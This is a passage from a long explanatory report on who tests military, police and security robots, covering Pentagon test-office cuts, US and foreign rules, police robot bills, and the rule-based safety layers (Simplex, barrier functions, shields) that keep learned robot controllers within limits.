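DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO's table shows that 173 is the number that remained, although Breaking Defense describes it as the size of the list before 90 programmes left. Some of the removed programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee some others.

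The office's staff shrank faster than its list of programmes. It had about 2.1 programmes for each authorised civilian post before the order and about 3.8 afterwards, with 173 programmes and 45 posts. This measure is rough because it includes administrators and leaves out military staff, but it fits what the remaining assessors told GAO, which was that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know. They also had trouble getting raw test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit that manages the data.

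These assessors warned that weapons could now reach troops with undocumented faults. They have an obvious interest in saying so. Military Times also notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon, but a shortage of testers would make such a case harder to find.

Hegseth said he made the cut because an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected it to save $300 million a year. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, he described the wider policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This means the Pentagon will accept more failed purchases if troops get useful equipment sooner. That can be a good trade when a failed purchase only wastes money, but it is a worse one for an armed robot, because the Pentagon uses operational tests to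 find out whether a fault would hurt someone in the field.

Members of the two armed services committees who openly oppose the reorganisation wrote in a letter of 12 August 2026 that the Pentagon had published no analysis to support the cut (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also complained that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. The law they quote requires an unclassified version for Congress but does not plainly require a public one. Without the reports, outsiders lose their best regular record of which American weapons failed their tests.

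### The gap for fast-track programmes

Robots are likely candidates for the Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition", which skips some of the usual steps to field new equipment quickly. In fiscal year 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes. According to Military Times, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 as of February 2026.

The law that created DOT&E's duties predates this route and does not mention it. The office's staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Autonomous weapons would still be subject to Directive 3000.09, whose testing duties apply on every route and which counts a prototype as fielded once troops use it in real operations. But there would be no outside check that the service did the tests properly. GAO asked whether Congress should add fast-track programmes to the office's duties, but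 made no formal recommendation.

Independent testing need not slow such a programme much. In an earlier report from December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans a purchase and let them test in repeated short rounds. The department fully agreed with seven of that report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one.

### Rules that may change

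*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on 8 June that the president was directing the armed forces to adopt AI faster. The presidential memorandum also ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September. No new version had been made public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text still applies.

The definitions are the first thing to check in any rewrite of the directive, because they determine which weapons senior officials review. Just Security argued in July that the definitions need an update but not an overhaul. If a new directive classed almost any weapon as semi-autonomous as long as a human briefly confirmed its use, many more weapons would escape review even if the testing rules stayed the same. Congress could limit such changes by putting a definition into law. S. 4656, a pending U.S. Senate bill, uses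 nearly the same definition of an autonomous weapon as the 2023 directive.

The Pentagon is reorganising how it buys robots. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. Its planners want to talk to Congress about what power it should have to buy equipment. If one headquarters both buys robots and leads their use in war, it will have two reasons to want them to pass their tests. The deadlines Vincent lists cover career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not who will test the command's robots.

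The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 proposes the most detailed new rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and add testing criteria. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or shut them down, fail-safes that return them to manual control, and records of how they selected their targets. An investigator could use those records to find out whether the patrol robot's camera misread a scene or its guard approved a bad suggestion.

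The committee also wants a repository of incidents, including system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful part of the bill, because near misses are much more common than deaths and testers could learn from them sooner. The repository's value to outside testers would depend on who is allowed to read it.

DOT&E would have to ensure that these weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. That is a large job for an office with 45 civilian posts, and it would be hard to do with two-thirds less funding, as the Pentagon's latest budget request proposes. According to the lawmakers' August letter, the defence act for 2026 already orders the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its work.

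Most of the Senate text comes from a bill that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, two days before the committee finished its draft. The Republican majority accepted it, so legal rules for testing autonomous weapons have some support in both parties. The committee also supports the weapons themselves and wants the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Democrats have made several separate proposals on military AI, including Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act.

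The House text is less detailed than the Senate's. The House Armed Services Committee included a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, next to one on deploying AI models rapidly. Requiring an update lets the Pentagon decide the policy's content, whereas the Senate text would set much of it in law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December 2026, when the final act had not yet become law. This bill refers to a joint explanatory statement, so it is probably the version that the two chambers negotiated. It has sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, the availability of DOT&E's annual reports, a repository for test data, and an alternative test pathway for some programmes. The first two subjects match complaints in the August letter. This repository is for test results,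 unlike the Senate committee's repository of incidents.

### Arrangements outside the United States

None of the main arrangements elsewhere creates an office like DOT&E, with a legal duty to oversee the buyer's tests. The most widely shared obligation comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires members to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom and China are members. The United States is not, but it carries out legal reviews under its own policy.

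An Article 36 review needs test results. A lawyer cannot judge whether the armed patrol robot can tell a fighter from an electrician without knowing how often it confuses the two at different distances and in different light. But the article does not specify who must supply that evidence. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish what it finds, so a ministry can complete a review using only the maker's figures.

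Britain's Ministry of Defence has gone further with JSP 936, an internal rulebook on dependable AI published in November 2024. It covers the whole life of an AI system, from design and testing to use and disposal, and makes named senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for it, so a worried engineer has someone to go to. But decisions about the robots stay inside the ministry that buys them, and because JSP 936 is policy, not law, the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament.

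NATO mostly leaves testing to its members. Its 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of reliability, under which AI systems should undergo testing and assurance throughout their life cycles. The Pentagon adopted a very similar principle in 2020. NATO also set up a review board to help apply such principles, but members can field a robot without passing an independent NATO test.

China publishes much less about its testing. In 2022 it issued regulations on testing military equipment, and state media described performance tests, then operational tests, then assessment in service. On paper, this resembles the American sequence. The Chinese military runs the process itself and publishes no regular account of which weapons failed, so outsiders cannot tell how independent its testers are.

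Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, adopted guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. The principles call for risk assessments during design, testing and deployment, but leave each state to choose the tester. A United Nations group of government experts has discussed these weapons under the treaty for years, and was asked to draft elements of a possible agreement for the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. Even a protocol adopted in November would not yet bind any state, because it takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it.

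## Who tests police and security robots?

No federal agency in the United States has to approve a police robot before officers use it. The Pentagon's sequence of developmental tests, operational tests and senior review has no civilian counterpart, so in most places a police department can buy the unarmed patrol robot relying only on the maker's own figures. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, writes that little now prevents agencies from deploying even armed robots.

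Drones are a partial exception, because the Federal Aviation Administration controls the airspace and police need its permission for some flights, such as those beyond the pilot's sight. Police interest is growing fast: Lipton (2026), in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, reported that hundreds of departments had completed a required step towards programmes that send a drone to an emergency call. But aviation regulators mainly care about collisions and crashes, so a drone could meet their requirements and still follow the wrong person.

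American police have voluntary test methods, occasional federal trials and, in some places, a vote by local politicians, but no approval process for robots.

### What the NIST tests measure

The test methods come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. The Department of Homeland Security began paying for the work in 2005 because bomb squads and fire departments were buying robots and could not tell which were good and which were only well marketed. NIST now has more than 50 methods for ground, air and water robots. A committee that equally represents robot makers, emergency responders and test administrators votes on which methods become formal standards.

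NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* gives each method four parts: an apparatus, a procedure, a metric and a definition of a fault. In the stair test, the apparatus is a staircase of a fixed steepness, which any laboratory can build cheaply. The operator follows a script, and the metric is the number of completed climbs and the time they took. A fault is any failure that stops the run, such as a stuck robot or a crash in the control software. Other methods cover doors, kerbs, dark hallways, radio range and the smallest symbol an operator can read through the robot's camera. The operator cannot see the robot directly and has to rely on the screen, as an officer would.

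In one driving test, the robot has to stay balanced while driving along two parallel rails. Testers set the rails to match the width of each robot's wheels or tracks, so large and small robots have the same margin of error before they fall off.

The robot repeats each task because one success could be luck. It passes if it completes 10 repetitions without a fault, 20 with no more than one, or 30 with no more than three. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi, who developed the methods at NIST, describe this as roughly 80% reliability with 80% confidence, and a calculation supports this. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time has about an 11% chance (0.8 to the power 10) of completing 10 repetitions without a fault. The further chances at 20 and 30 repetitions raise its overall chance of passing to about 20%, so it will fail about 80% of the time. A less reliable robot will fail more often.

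Most of these tests take less than an hour each, and a reliable robot can complete 20 to 30 of them in about three days. Outside testing need not be slow, but these tests are quick partly because the tasks are simple and the required reliability is low. A bomb technician whose robot slips on the stairs can usually try again, but a patrol robot that stopped for pedestrians only four times out of five would be unacceptable. NIST lets a test's sponsor require higher reliability, but a stricter threshold needs many more repetitions.

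Buyers have used the test methods to specify more than $60 million worth of robots for soldiers, bomb squads and hazardous-materials teams. A police department can require in its contract that the robot climb wet steel stairs at 45 degrees, and then compare bids using results from different laboratories. Jacoff and colleagues say the methods have given users more capable and reliable robots. This is plausible, since makers who know the test will design for it, but Jacoff and colleagues run the programme and offer no before-and-after figures.

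NIST doesn't decide which robots are good enough. It publishes ways to measure them and leaves the pass mark to each group of users.

### What the NIST tests leave out

The robot's maker supplies the operator for these tests. NIST wants an expert operator so that the score reflects the best the robot can do. Police trainees can then measure themselves against the expert, and a trainee who completes tasks at half the expert's rate scores 50%. This is a sensible way to compare robots, but the expert's score overestimates what a tired officer will achieve with the robot at night. Senator Roth complained about much the same practice in weapons testing.

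NIST says that the tests "are not intended to surprise anybody" and encourages makers to practise them. Practice does little harm when the task is climbing stairs, because a robot that has learned to climb the test stairs can probably climb others like them. It is a bigger problem with a learned perception system. If a maker trains its person-detecting network on the same mannequins that the tester will use, the score is a poor measure of how well the network detects real people.

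The largest omission in NIST's tests is autonomous decisions about people. NIST defines a response robot as one that a person operates remotely. It lists autonomy among its measures, and one hallway test checks whether a robot can map the corridor and find hazard labels by itself. But none of the tasks it describes has a pedestrian stepping into the robot's path, and none requires the robot to tell an intruder from an electrician. The officer makes those judgments when a robot is remotely operated, so NIST had little reason to test them. Once a learned layer makes them, a robot can have excellent scores for stairs, doors and radio range while nobody outside the company knows how often it fails to detect a child.

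### The El Paso assessment

The Department of Homeland Security also has people who might use robots try them out. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026), a department press release of 29 October, describes a field assessment in El Paso, Texas. First responders tried the Cerberus, which RADēCO builds on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The Cerberus has cameras, an arm and room for environmental sensors. They also assessed radios that form their own network, which matter because a remotely operated robot is useless if it loses contact with its operator deep inside a building.

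The department presents the work as part of its research on autonomous systems, but the release describes responders moving the robot remotely. The release gives no scores or pass mark.

An assessment of this kind helps a department find out whether a tool is useful. Responders may discover that the arm can't reach a door handle or that the controls don't work with gloves on, and they can learn this without a pass threshold. In a pass-or-fail test, someone sets the threshold beforehand and accepts that the robot may fail. For example, a tester might require the patrol robot to stop for a crouching person in 299 trials out of 300. If it stops in only 290, it fails, even if the guards liked it. The El Paso assessment could help a police chief decide whether a Cerberus would be useful, but it couldn't show whether one is safe around the public.

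### San Francisco and local approval

California has gone furthest in requiring police to get approval for military equipment. The governor signed AB 481 in September 2021, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2021). The law requires a police force to get its governing body, usually a city council, to approve a public policy on military equipment before the force seeks any. The City of Marina reprints this clause in its municipal code. The force must then publish an annual report and hold a public meeting, and the council can withdraw its approval for any type of equipment.

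The City of San Diego's *Assembly Bill (AB) 481* lists the first category as "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles". This covers both armed and unarmed robots. However, a police force could argue that the category excludes robots that patrol on their own, because they have no remote pilot. These are the robots whose decisions most need checking.

In 2022 San Francisco's police sought approval for powers that included killing with a robot. The city's Board of Supervisors agreed on 29 November by 8 votes to 3. Har and Lauer reported that police could use robots carrying explosives, as Dallas police had, when lives were at stake and no alternative was available. In the department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the police chief called this "a last resort option". These conditions limit when officers may use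 the robot, but they don't require anyone to test the robot, its radio link or its detonator.

San Francisco's supervisors must vote twice to pass a city law. After a fierce public outcry following the first vote, they voted a week later to ban the use of robots for deadly force. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) describes the second vote as unanimous, while ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* reports an 8–3 vote, with five supervisors changing sides. KQED reported that the board also sent the question back for more work, so the ban was initially an interim measure.

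The episode is good evidence that a public vote can stop a police force from doing something unpopular, but weaker evidence that councils can supervise machines over the long run. Lipton and Hussain (2026) write in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that the city's police have flown drones regularly for two years in ways that outpaced the written policy and evaded local and state oversight. Both work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigns against such uses, and the police may disagree.

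### State bills

Most state proposals would ban armed robots, and they differ mainly on whether the ban includes the police.

California's AB 2681, which did cover police, would have made it an offence to make, sell or operate a robot equipped with a weapon. It passed both chambers unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom wrote that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to deliver "less-lethal force", such as gas, against armed suspects behind barricades. Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) found his wording almost identical to the police lobby's. His reason rests partly on the factual claim that a robot protects officers and ends standoffs with less harm. Researchers could test this by comparing injuries in similar standoffs with and without robots, but the veto did not depend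 on any such study. A narrower bill about consumer robots reached the state Senate in 2025, and Daily Journal's *'Killer robots' bill debate turns tense over exception for police* (2025) shows that the police exception was still contentious.

The Massachusetts House passed H.5444 in May 2026 by 155 votes to 1. When someone's life is in danger, the text in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* lets police use an armed robot for "the destruction of property", such as breaking down a door, but not against a person. The Daily Hampshire Gazette described the permitted uses more broadly, reporting that police could still use armed robots for bomb disposal or "imminent threats".

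The bill mentions testing only in exemptions from its ban. Police could have armed robots for "development, evaluation, testing, education or training", and the attorney general could grant companies waivers to test technology against weaponised robots. The police clause seems to contain a drafting mistake, because it covers testing related to property destruction and to the clause itself but not to bomb disposal, the most common use. Nobody would have to test a robot before deploying it. Police would report every quarter on each use, including its target and purpose, but would not have to say whether the robot malfunctioned or hurt anyone. The state's public safety secretary would write the detailed regulations and could perhaps require both testing before deployment and reports of malfunctions and injuries.

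The bill had not become law by the legislature's normal deadline of 31 July. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) still listed it in the Senate's Ways and Means Committee on 2 September, with no action since 21 May. New rules allow formal sessions after July for bills in conference committees, where the two chambers settle their differences, according to Healy's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026). This is little help to the bill because the Senate has never passed it. Its best remaining chance may be for lawmakers to fold it into a larger economic development package, a possibility the law firm Mintz raised in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*. Otherwise it will expire with the session in early January 2027.

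A much stricter proposal, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3049* (2025), would bar police from using armed robots, using robots for surveillance, or using any robot "in any manner that can potentially cause injury". No test could show that a robot complies with that last clause, since any robot heavy enough to open a door can potentially injure someone. Read literally, the clause might even ban bomb-disposal robots. Senators have introduced versions of the bill since the 2021–22 session but have not passed one. A separate New York bill, described in Popular Science, would prohibit civilians from arming robots.

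A few states already have partial bans. An older ACLU post lists Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin as prohibiting weaponised drones, while North Dakota prohibited only lethal weapons on police drones. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, therefore goes a little too far in writing on 30 November that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots, though this is true of most of the country.

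### A ban, a local vote or a certificate

In June 2026, EFF set out the terms of the ban it wants on weaponised police robots. The ban would cover drones and ground robots, prohibit using them to inflict any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets or tasers, and stop cities from buying weaponised machines. EFF argues that whether police arm their drones now depends more on the ethics of the companies than on any law. Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, pledged in 2022 not to weaponise their products, but companies' ethics can change. Adam Bry, who runs the drone company Skydio, a major police supplier, has since said it was a mistake to suggest the company would stop the military from arming its drones.

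Campus Guardian Angel planned to pilot its drones in Georgia and Florida schools in autumn 2026. The drones would distract a gunman, ram him or spray him with irritant. EFF points out that the public demonstrations show drones hitting mannequins that stand still in tidy surroundings. A proper test would have a moving target, a crowd of fleeing pupils and a shooter who fires at the drone while children are behind it.

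The Policing Project wants a moratorium on robots that use force, partly because the law shields police from liability and oversight is weak. Better test scores would not fix either problem. Unlike a ban, a moratorium could end once oversight improved.

Supporters of local approval would let each community decide. This answers the objection that people near a robot never chose the risk, at least to the extent that their council represents them. But while a council can read a policy on when police may send the robot, it has no technical means of finding out how often the camera network misses a person in the rain. It will usually have to ask the police or the manufacturer, and both have an interest in getting the robot approved.

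Certification would fill that gap. An independent laboratory would test a robot for a stated use, and police could deploy only models that had passed. None of the bills above requires this. Each certificate would have to be limited to a specific use, because police use robots for different jobs. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) sorts these jobs into first response, use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing. A robot that is safe for searching an empty building may be dangerous in a crowd. The certificate would also have to be renewed when the maker retrained the network. Certifying an armed robot would make it easier for a police chief to ask for an armed robot, which is what supporters of a ban fear.

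These positions can be combined. Most police robots are unarmed, and a ban on armed robots would not stop an unarmed one from knocking people over. A council could refuse to vote on an unarmed robot until it had an independent test report, and could still reject a robot that passed. For armed robots, it matters more that testing comes before approval. Without a test that covers decisions about people, a certificate would show only that the robot can handle tasks like climbing stairs and opening doors, so a moratorium is the safer rule for now.

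### Europe's rules

The European Union has more law on this, but relies heavily on makers to assess their own systems. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but it does apply when a police force uses the same system for law enforcement.

The Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of police uses includes software that assesses the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will offend, and a separate entry covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Makers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. But the Act does not list systems that detect a person's presence without identifying or profiling them. The patrol robot's most safety-critical network could therefore fall outside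 the high-risk duties unless it counts as a safety component of a regulated product, which can also make a system high-risk.

For most of the listed police uses, the maker checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. For remote identification, an outside body must assess the system if the maker has not fully applied official European standards. When the customer is a police force, that body is a public supervisor, generally the data protection authority. This authority is independent of both maker and user, though its staff may know more about privacy than about robots. In an urgent case, police can start using a high-risk system before it is authorised, provided they request authorisation without undue delay.

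These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. On that timetable, a European police force can buy a high-risk system throughout 2026 without any of these checks. The Act's restrictions on live facial recognition in public places have applied since February 2025.

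The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to requiring independent tests of a robot's physical safety. Manufacturers can certify most machines themselves, but an outside organisation approved by a member state must assess any safety function that depends on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A learned system that decides when the patrol robot should brake for people is the obvious candidate. It is unclear whether the phrase covers a network that engineers freeze after training, since it evolves during development but not in use. If frozen networks don't count, most of today's robots won't need the outside assessment.

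A larger gap is that the regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for military or police purposes. It would cover a Spot that a police force buys off the shelf, but not a robot built for the police. The public may therefore get more protection from a warehouse robot than from one designed to confront them.

### Private security robots

Security companies use patrol robots in car parks and shopping centres, where there are often children but few police officers. Many American states license human guards, but robots need no equivalent licence.

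In July 2016, a Knightscope K5, a patrol robot weighing about 300 pounds, collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in California. His parents said it knocked him face down and ran over his foot. He had a scrape and some swelling. Knightscope said the robot had swerved to avoid him, that he ran backwards into its path, and that it stopped. The company apologised, and the shopping centre took its robots out of service for a time.

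In support of its account, Knightscope said the robot's log recorded no vibration alert and no motor fault of the kind an obstacle would cause. That log would also fit the parents' account if the sensors were not sensitive enough to detect a small child's foot. An outside investigator could have settled the matter by driving the robot over a weighted dummy and reading the log, but no agency had a duty to do so.

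The accident also suggests a test that a designer might not think of, in which a child-sized dummy moves backwards into the robot's path from the side. At full speed, the invented patrol robot would hit anyone who stepped into its path less than 1.6 metres ahead and stayed there, even with perfect perception. Better training data would not prevent this, so the robot would have to drive more slowly wherever a child could appear at close range.

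## How does a rule-based layer keep a learned controller within limits?

A speed limit would partly solve the problem of a child stepping out at close range. At 1 metre per second, the invented patrol robot stops within 0.55 metres, about a third of the distance it needs at full speed. Knowing where to slow down is harder. A list of the site's doorways, hedges and parking bays would miss a van that somebody parked by the fence this morning. A trained network might recognise that a child could be standing behind the van, but nobody can check beforehand that it will. Layered control leaves this judgement to the learned layer and has the rule-based layer enforce a few limits that are simple enough to check.

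### Why engineers combine the two

The motion of a heavy machine can be hard to describe with equations. *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Heydari Shahna and Mattila, 2025) describes a 6,000-kilogram wheeled robot in which electric motors drive pumps, which power hydraulic motors that turn the wheels through gears. This whole chain is so difficult to model that many conventional controllers leave out how the wheels grip and slip. A network trained on recordings of the robot's own motion can be more precise, but it becomes unreliable when the robot encounters forces that weren't in the recordings, and no set of recordings can include them all.

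Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, argue that better training can make a robot much less likely to hurt someone but can never guarantee safety. They say the guarantee has to come from outside machine learning, for example from physical equations that predict a collision. This is slightly overstated, since researchers have proved limits on the behaviour of some neural-network controllers. But Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that learned systems are often too complex and changeable for such proofs. For networks that interpret camera images, there is also no exact statement to prove, because nobody can define "person" mathematically.

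A separate rule-based layer also helps with retraining. It does not depend on how the learned controller works, so a proof about it still holds after engineers change the network, which is valuable when a network can change in a day. Hobbs and colleagues add that the learned controller still has to be reasonably trustworthy on its own. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) goes further and calls for joint checks of the whole system whenever engineers change any part of it. For example, the patrol robot's stopping distance will be the same after engineers retrain its network, but the rule-based layer may have to intervene far more often.

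The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test. It recommends the method partly because testers can try riskier behaviour when they can rely on the wrapper to stop the machine.

### Switching to a backup controller

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to try out new controllers on dangerous machinery. It has three parts. The learned controller normally drives the robot. A backup controller performs a much simpler action, such as braking in a straight line. A safety monitor checks many times a second whether the learned controller may keep driving. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) treats the learned part as untrustworthy by definition, so the monitor does not need to work out why a command is bad.

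The monitor must switch to the backup controller before the robot reaches a limit, while the backup can still keep the machine safe. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time.

Suppose the patrol robot is driving straight at the fence at 2 metres per second and needs 1.6 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot covers 0.2 metres between checks. When the fence is 1.7 metres away, the robot can still stop, but if it keeps going, the fence will be 1.5 metres away at the next check, which is too close. The monitor therefore predicts where the learned controller's command would put the robot by the next check, and passes the command only if the backup could still stop the robot in time from there. At 1.7 metres, it would reject the command and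 brake at once.

This rule makes the proof of safety short. The robot starts in a state that the backup controller can handle, and the monitor passes only commands that lead to another such state. So whenever the monitor rejects a command, the backup takes over in time. The proof relies on no assumptions about the learned controller, so it holds however badly that controller behaves.

The patrol robot's monitor can use a formula because braking in a straight line is simple. For more complicated machines, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre as the machine moves. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision system, for example, repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard, and it starts the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the ground. A longer prediction covers more complicated escapes, but it gives small errors more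 time to grow.

Engineers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. In one of the two systems that Nesti and colleagues built, a network balances a pendulum upright. The monitor combines the pendulum's angles and speeds into a single index, which reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup controller should be able to recover. The backup takes over at 1, and the network regains control only when the index falls to 0.1. If both switches used the same threshold, the two controllers might swap many times a second.

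### Correcting a command instead of switching

With Simplex, the patrol robot would drive at full speed until the last moment and then brake as hard as it could. A control barrier function instead lets the rule-based layer correct the learned controller's command only as much as safety requires.

The method starts with a formula for the robot's spare distance, which is the distance to the fence minus the distance it needs to stop:

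h = d − vτ − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the fence, v is the speed, τ is the 0.3-second delay before the brakes engage, and a is the braking deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The robot can still stop in time if h is positive, but not if h is negative.

The filter then limits how fast the spare distance may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The number α sets how cautious the filter is. If α is 1 per second, a robot with 1.4 metres to spare may use up that distance at no more than 1.4 metres per second. The permitted rate falls as h gets smaller, and when h reaches zero, it may not decrease any further. If h starts above zero, it therefore never becomes negative.

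To turn this into a limit on the robot's commands, let u be its acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u. The rate of change of h is therefore −v − τu − (v/a)u. Substituting this into the inequality and rearranging gives:

u ≤ (αh − v)/(τ + v/a)

Suppose the fence is 3 metres away and the robot is moving at 2 metres per second. Then h = 3 − 0.6 − 1 = 1.4 metres. With α at 1 per second, the acceleration limit is (1.4 − 2)/(0.3 + 1), or about −0.46 metres per second squared. If the learned controller commands a steady speed, the filter replaces that command with gentle braking at 0.46 metres per second squared. The filter does not change a command to brake at 1 metre per second squared, which is already within the limit.

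A smaller α makes the robot brake earlier and more gently. At 1 per second, the filter starts to slow a full-speed robot 3.6 metres from the fence. At 5 per second, it starts at 2 metres and brakes harder. Neither setting can require more than the brakes can deliver. Even when h is zero, the formula requires braking at v/(τ + v/a), which is always less than a. At full speed, that is about 1.54 metres per second squared, and the brakes can manage 2. Engineers have to check this for every filter, because a filter can't enforce a limit if doing so takes more braking than the machine has.

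This derivation assumes that each command takes effect at once and allows for the delay by keeping the distance vτ, here 0.6 metres, in reserve. On the real robot, every correction takes effect 0.3 seconds late, and a series of late corrections can make the speed swing up and down. A strict proof would apply the inequality to the robot's predicted position and speed at the moment the brakes respond.

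A robot that can also steer has many safe commands to choose from. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the safe command closest to the learned controller's. According to *Physical AI* (2026), even a filter that solves this problem correctly needs fresh estimates of where the robot is, with justified bounds on their error, and a fallback for when the problem has no solution.

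Filters produce smoother motion than Simplex, which reduces wear on the machine and jolts for any passengers, but they usually need more computing. Larger designs now often include them. *A Unified Control Framework, Mathematical Model, and Five-layer Closed-loop Case Study* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2026) puts a barrier function below layers that learn. The paper tries this only in a simulation of a single swinging arm. The target swing was 0.8 radians and the limit was 0.9, so the simulation barely tested the limit.

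### Removing forbidden actions

Some learned planners choose from a list of actions instead of setting an acceleration. A shield removes the dangerous actions from the list and lets the planner choose among the rest.

Suppose the patrol robot is again 3 metres from the fence at full speed, and its planner has three choices for the next second: keep going, slow to 1 metre per second, or stop. If it keeps going, it will be 1 metre from the fence and will need 1.6 metres to stop, so the shield removes that choice. If it slows down, it will be about 1.45 metres from the fence and will need only 0.55 metres to stop, so the shield allows that choice, along with stopping. The weapon interlock is in effect a shield with one forbidden action, although limits on force are much harder to define than limits on speed.

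Shields are also useful during training. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers can discourage collisions by subtracting points for them, but the right penalty is hard to choose. When Nesti and colleagues trained a small rover in simulation, they subtracted 100 points for a collision. They also subtracted a point for every step, so that the rover would not learn to avoid collisions by staying still. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such penalties do not guarantee safety once the robot is in use. A shield prevents the forbidden actions as long as it stays in place and its model of the robot is right. A robot that trained behind a shield may have learned to rely on it, so engineers should not assume they can remove it afterwards.

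*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes how the shield can also corrupt the robot's later training. Suppose the planner chooses full speed near the fence, the shield replaces this with a stop, and nothing bad happens. If the log records only the planner's choice, a later version trained on it will learn that full speed near a fence is harmless. The log therefore has to record both what the planner chose and what the robot did.

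*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a design in which a learned model ranks the possible actions and a separate shield for each type of robot body checks them. Because a shield will sometimes remove every action, the design includes an ordered series of fallbacks.

### Speed limits, geofences and emergency stops

The simplest rules need no prediction. A second system by Nesti and colleagues, a rover that drives along corridors, has three zones around it. When an obstacle enters the outer zone, the rule-based layer caps the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second. In the middle zone the cap is 1 metre per second, and in the inner zone the rover stops until a person allows it to continue. The designers set these values by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor. The zones therefore apply only to similar floors, and would need to be larger on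 a more slippery one.

A geofence is a boundary on a map that the robot must not cross. It can use the same stopping formula, with d as the distance to the boundary. The rule depends on an accurate estimate of the robot's position, which may come from satellite signals that an enemy can jam. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends such checks from single movements to whole missions by testing whether a command would still allow the vehicle to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

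Rules can also conflict. Suppose the patrol robot can avoid a person only by swerving across the geofence. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft design that deals with the most urgent danger first, even if this means crossing a boundary. A single system can instead search for a manoeuvre that satisfies every limit, but it costs more and takes longer to build. For the patrol robot, avoiding the person should take priority over staying inside the geofence, and engineers need to write that priority down before the robot has to use it.

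An emergency stop lets a person override everything else, preferably through a circuit that bypasses the robot's main computer. It is a poor defence against sudden danger because a guard who takes one second to press the button adds 2 metres to the stopping distance at full speed, for a total of 3.6 metres. If the button works by radio, a lost signal should also stop the robot, since otherwise the button will fail without anyone noticing.

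### What the proof assumes
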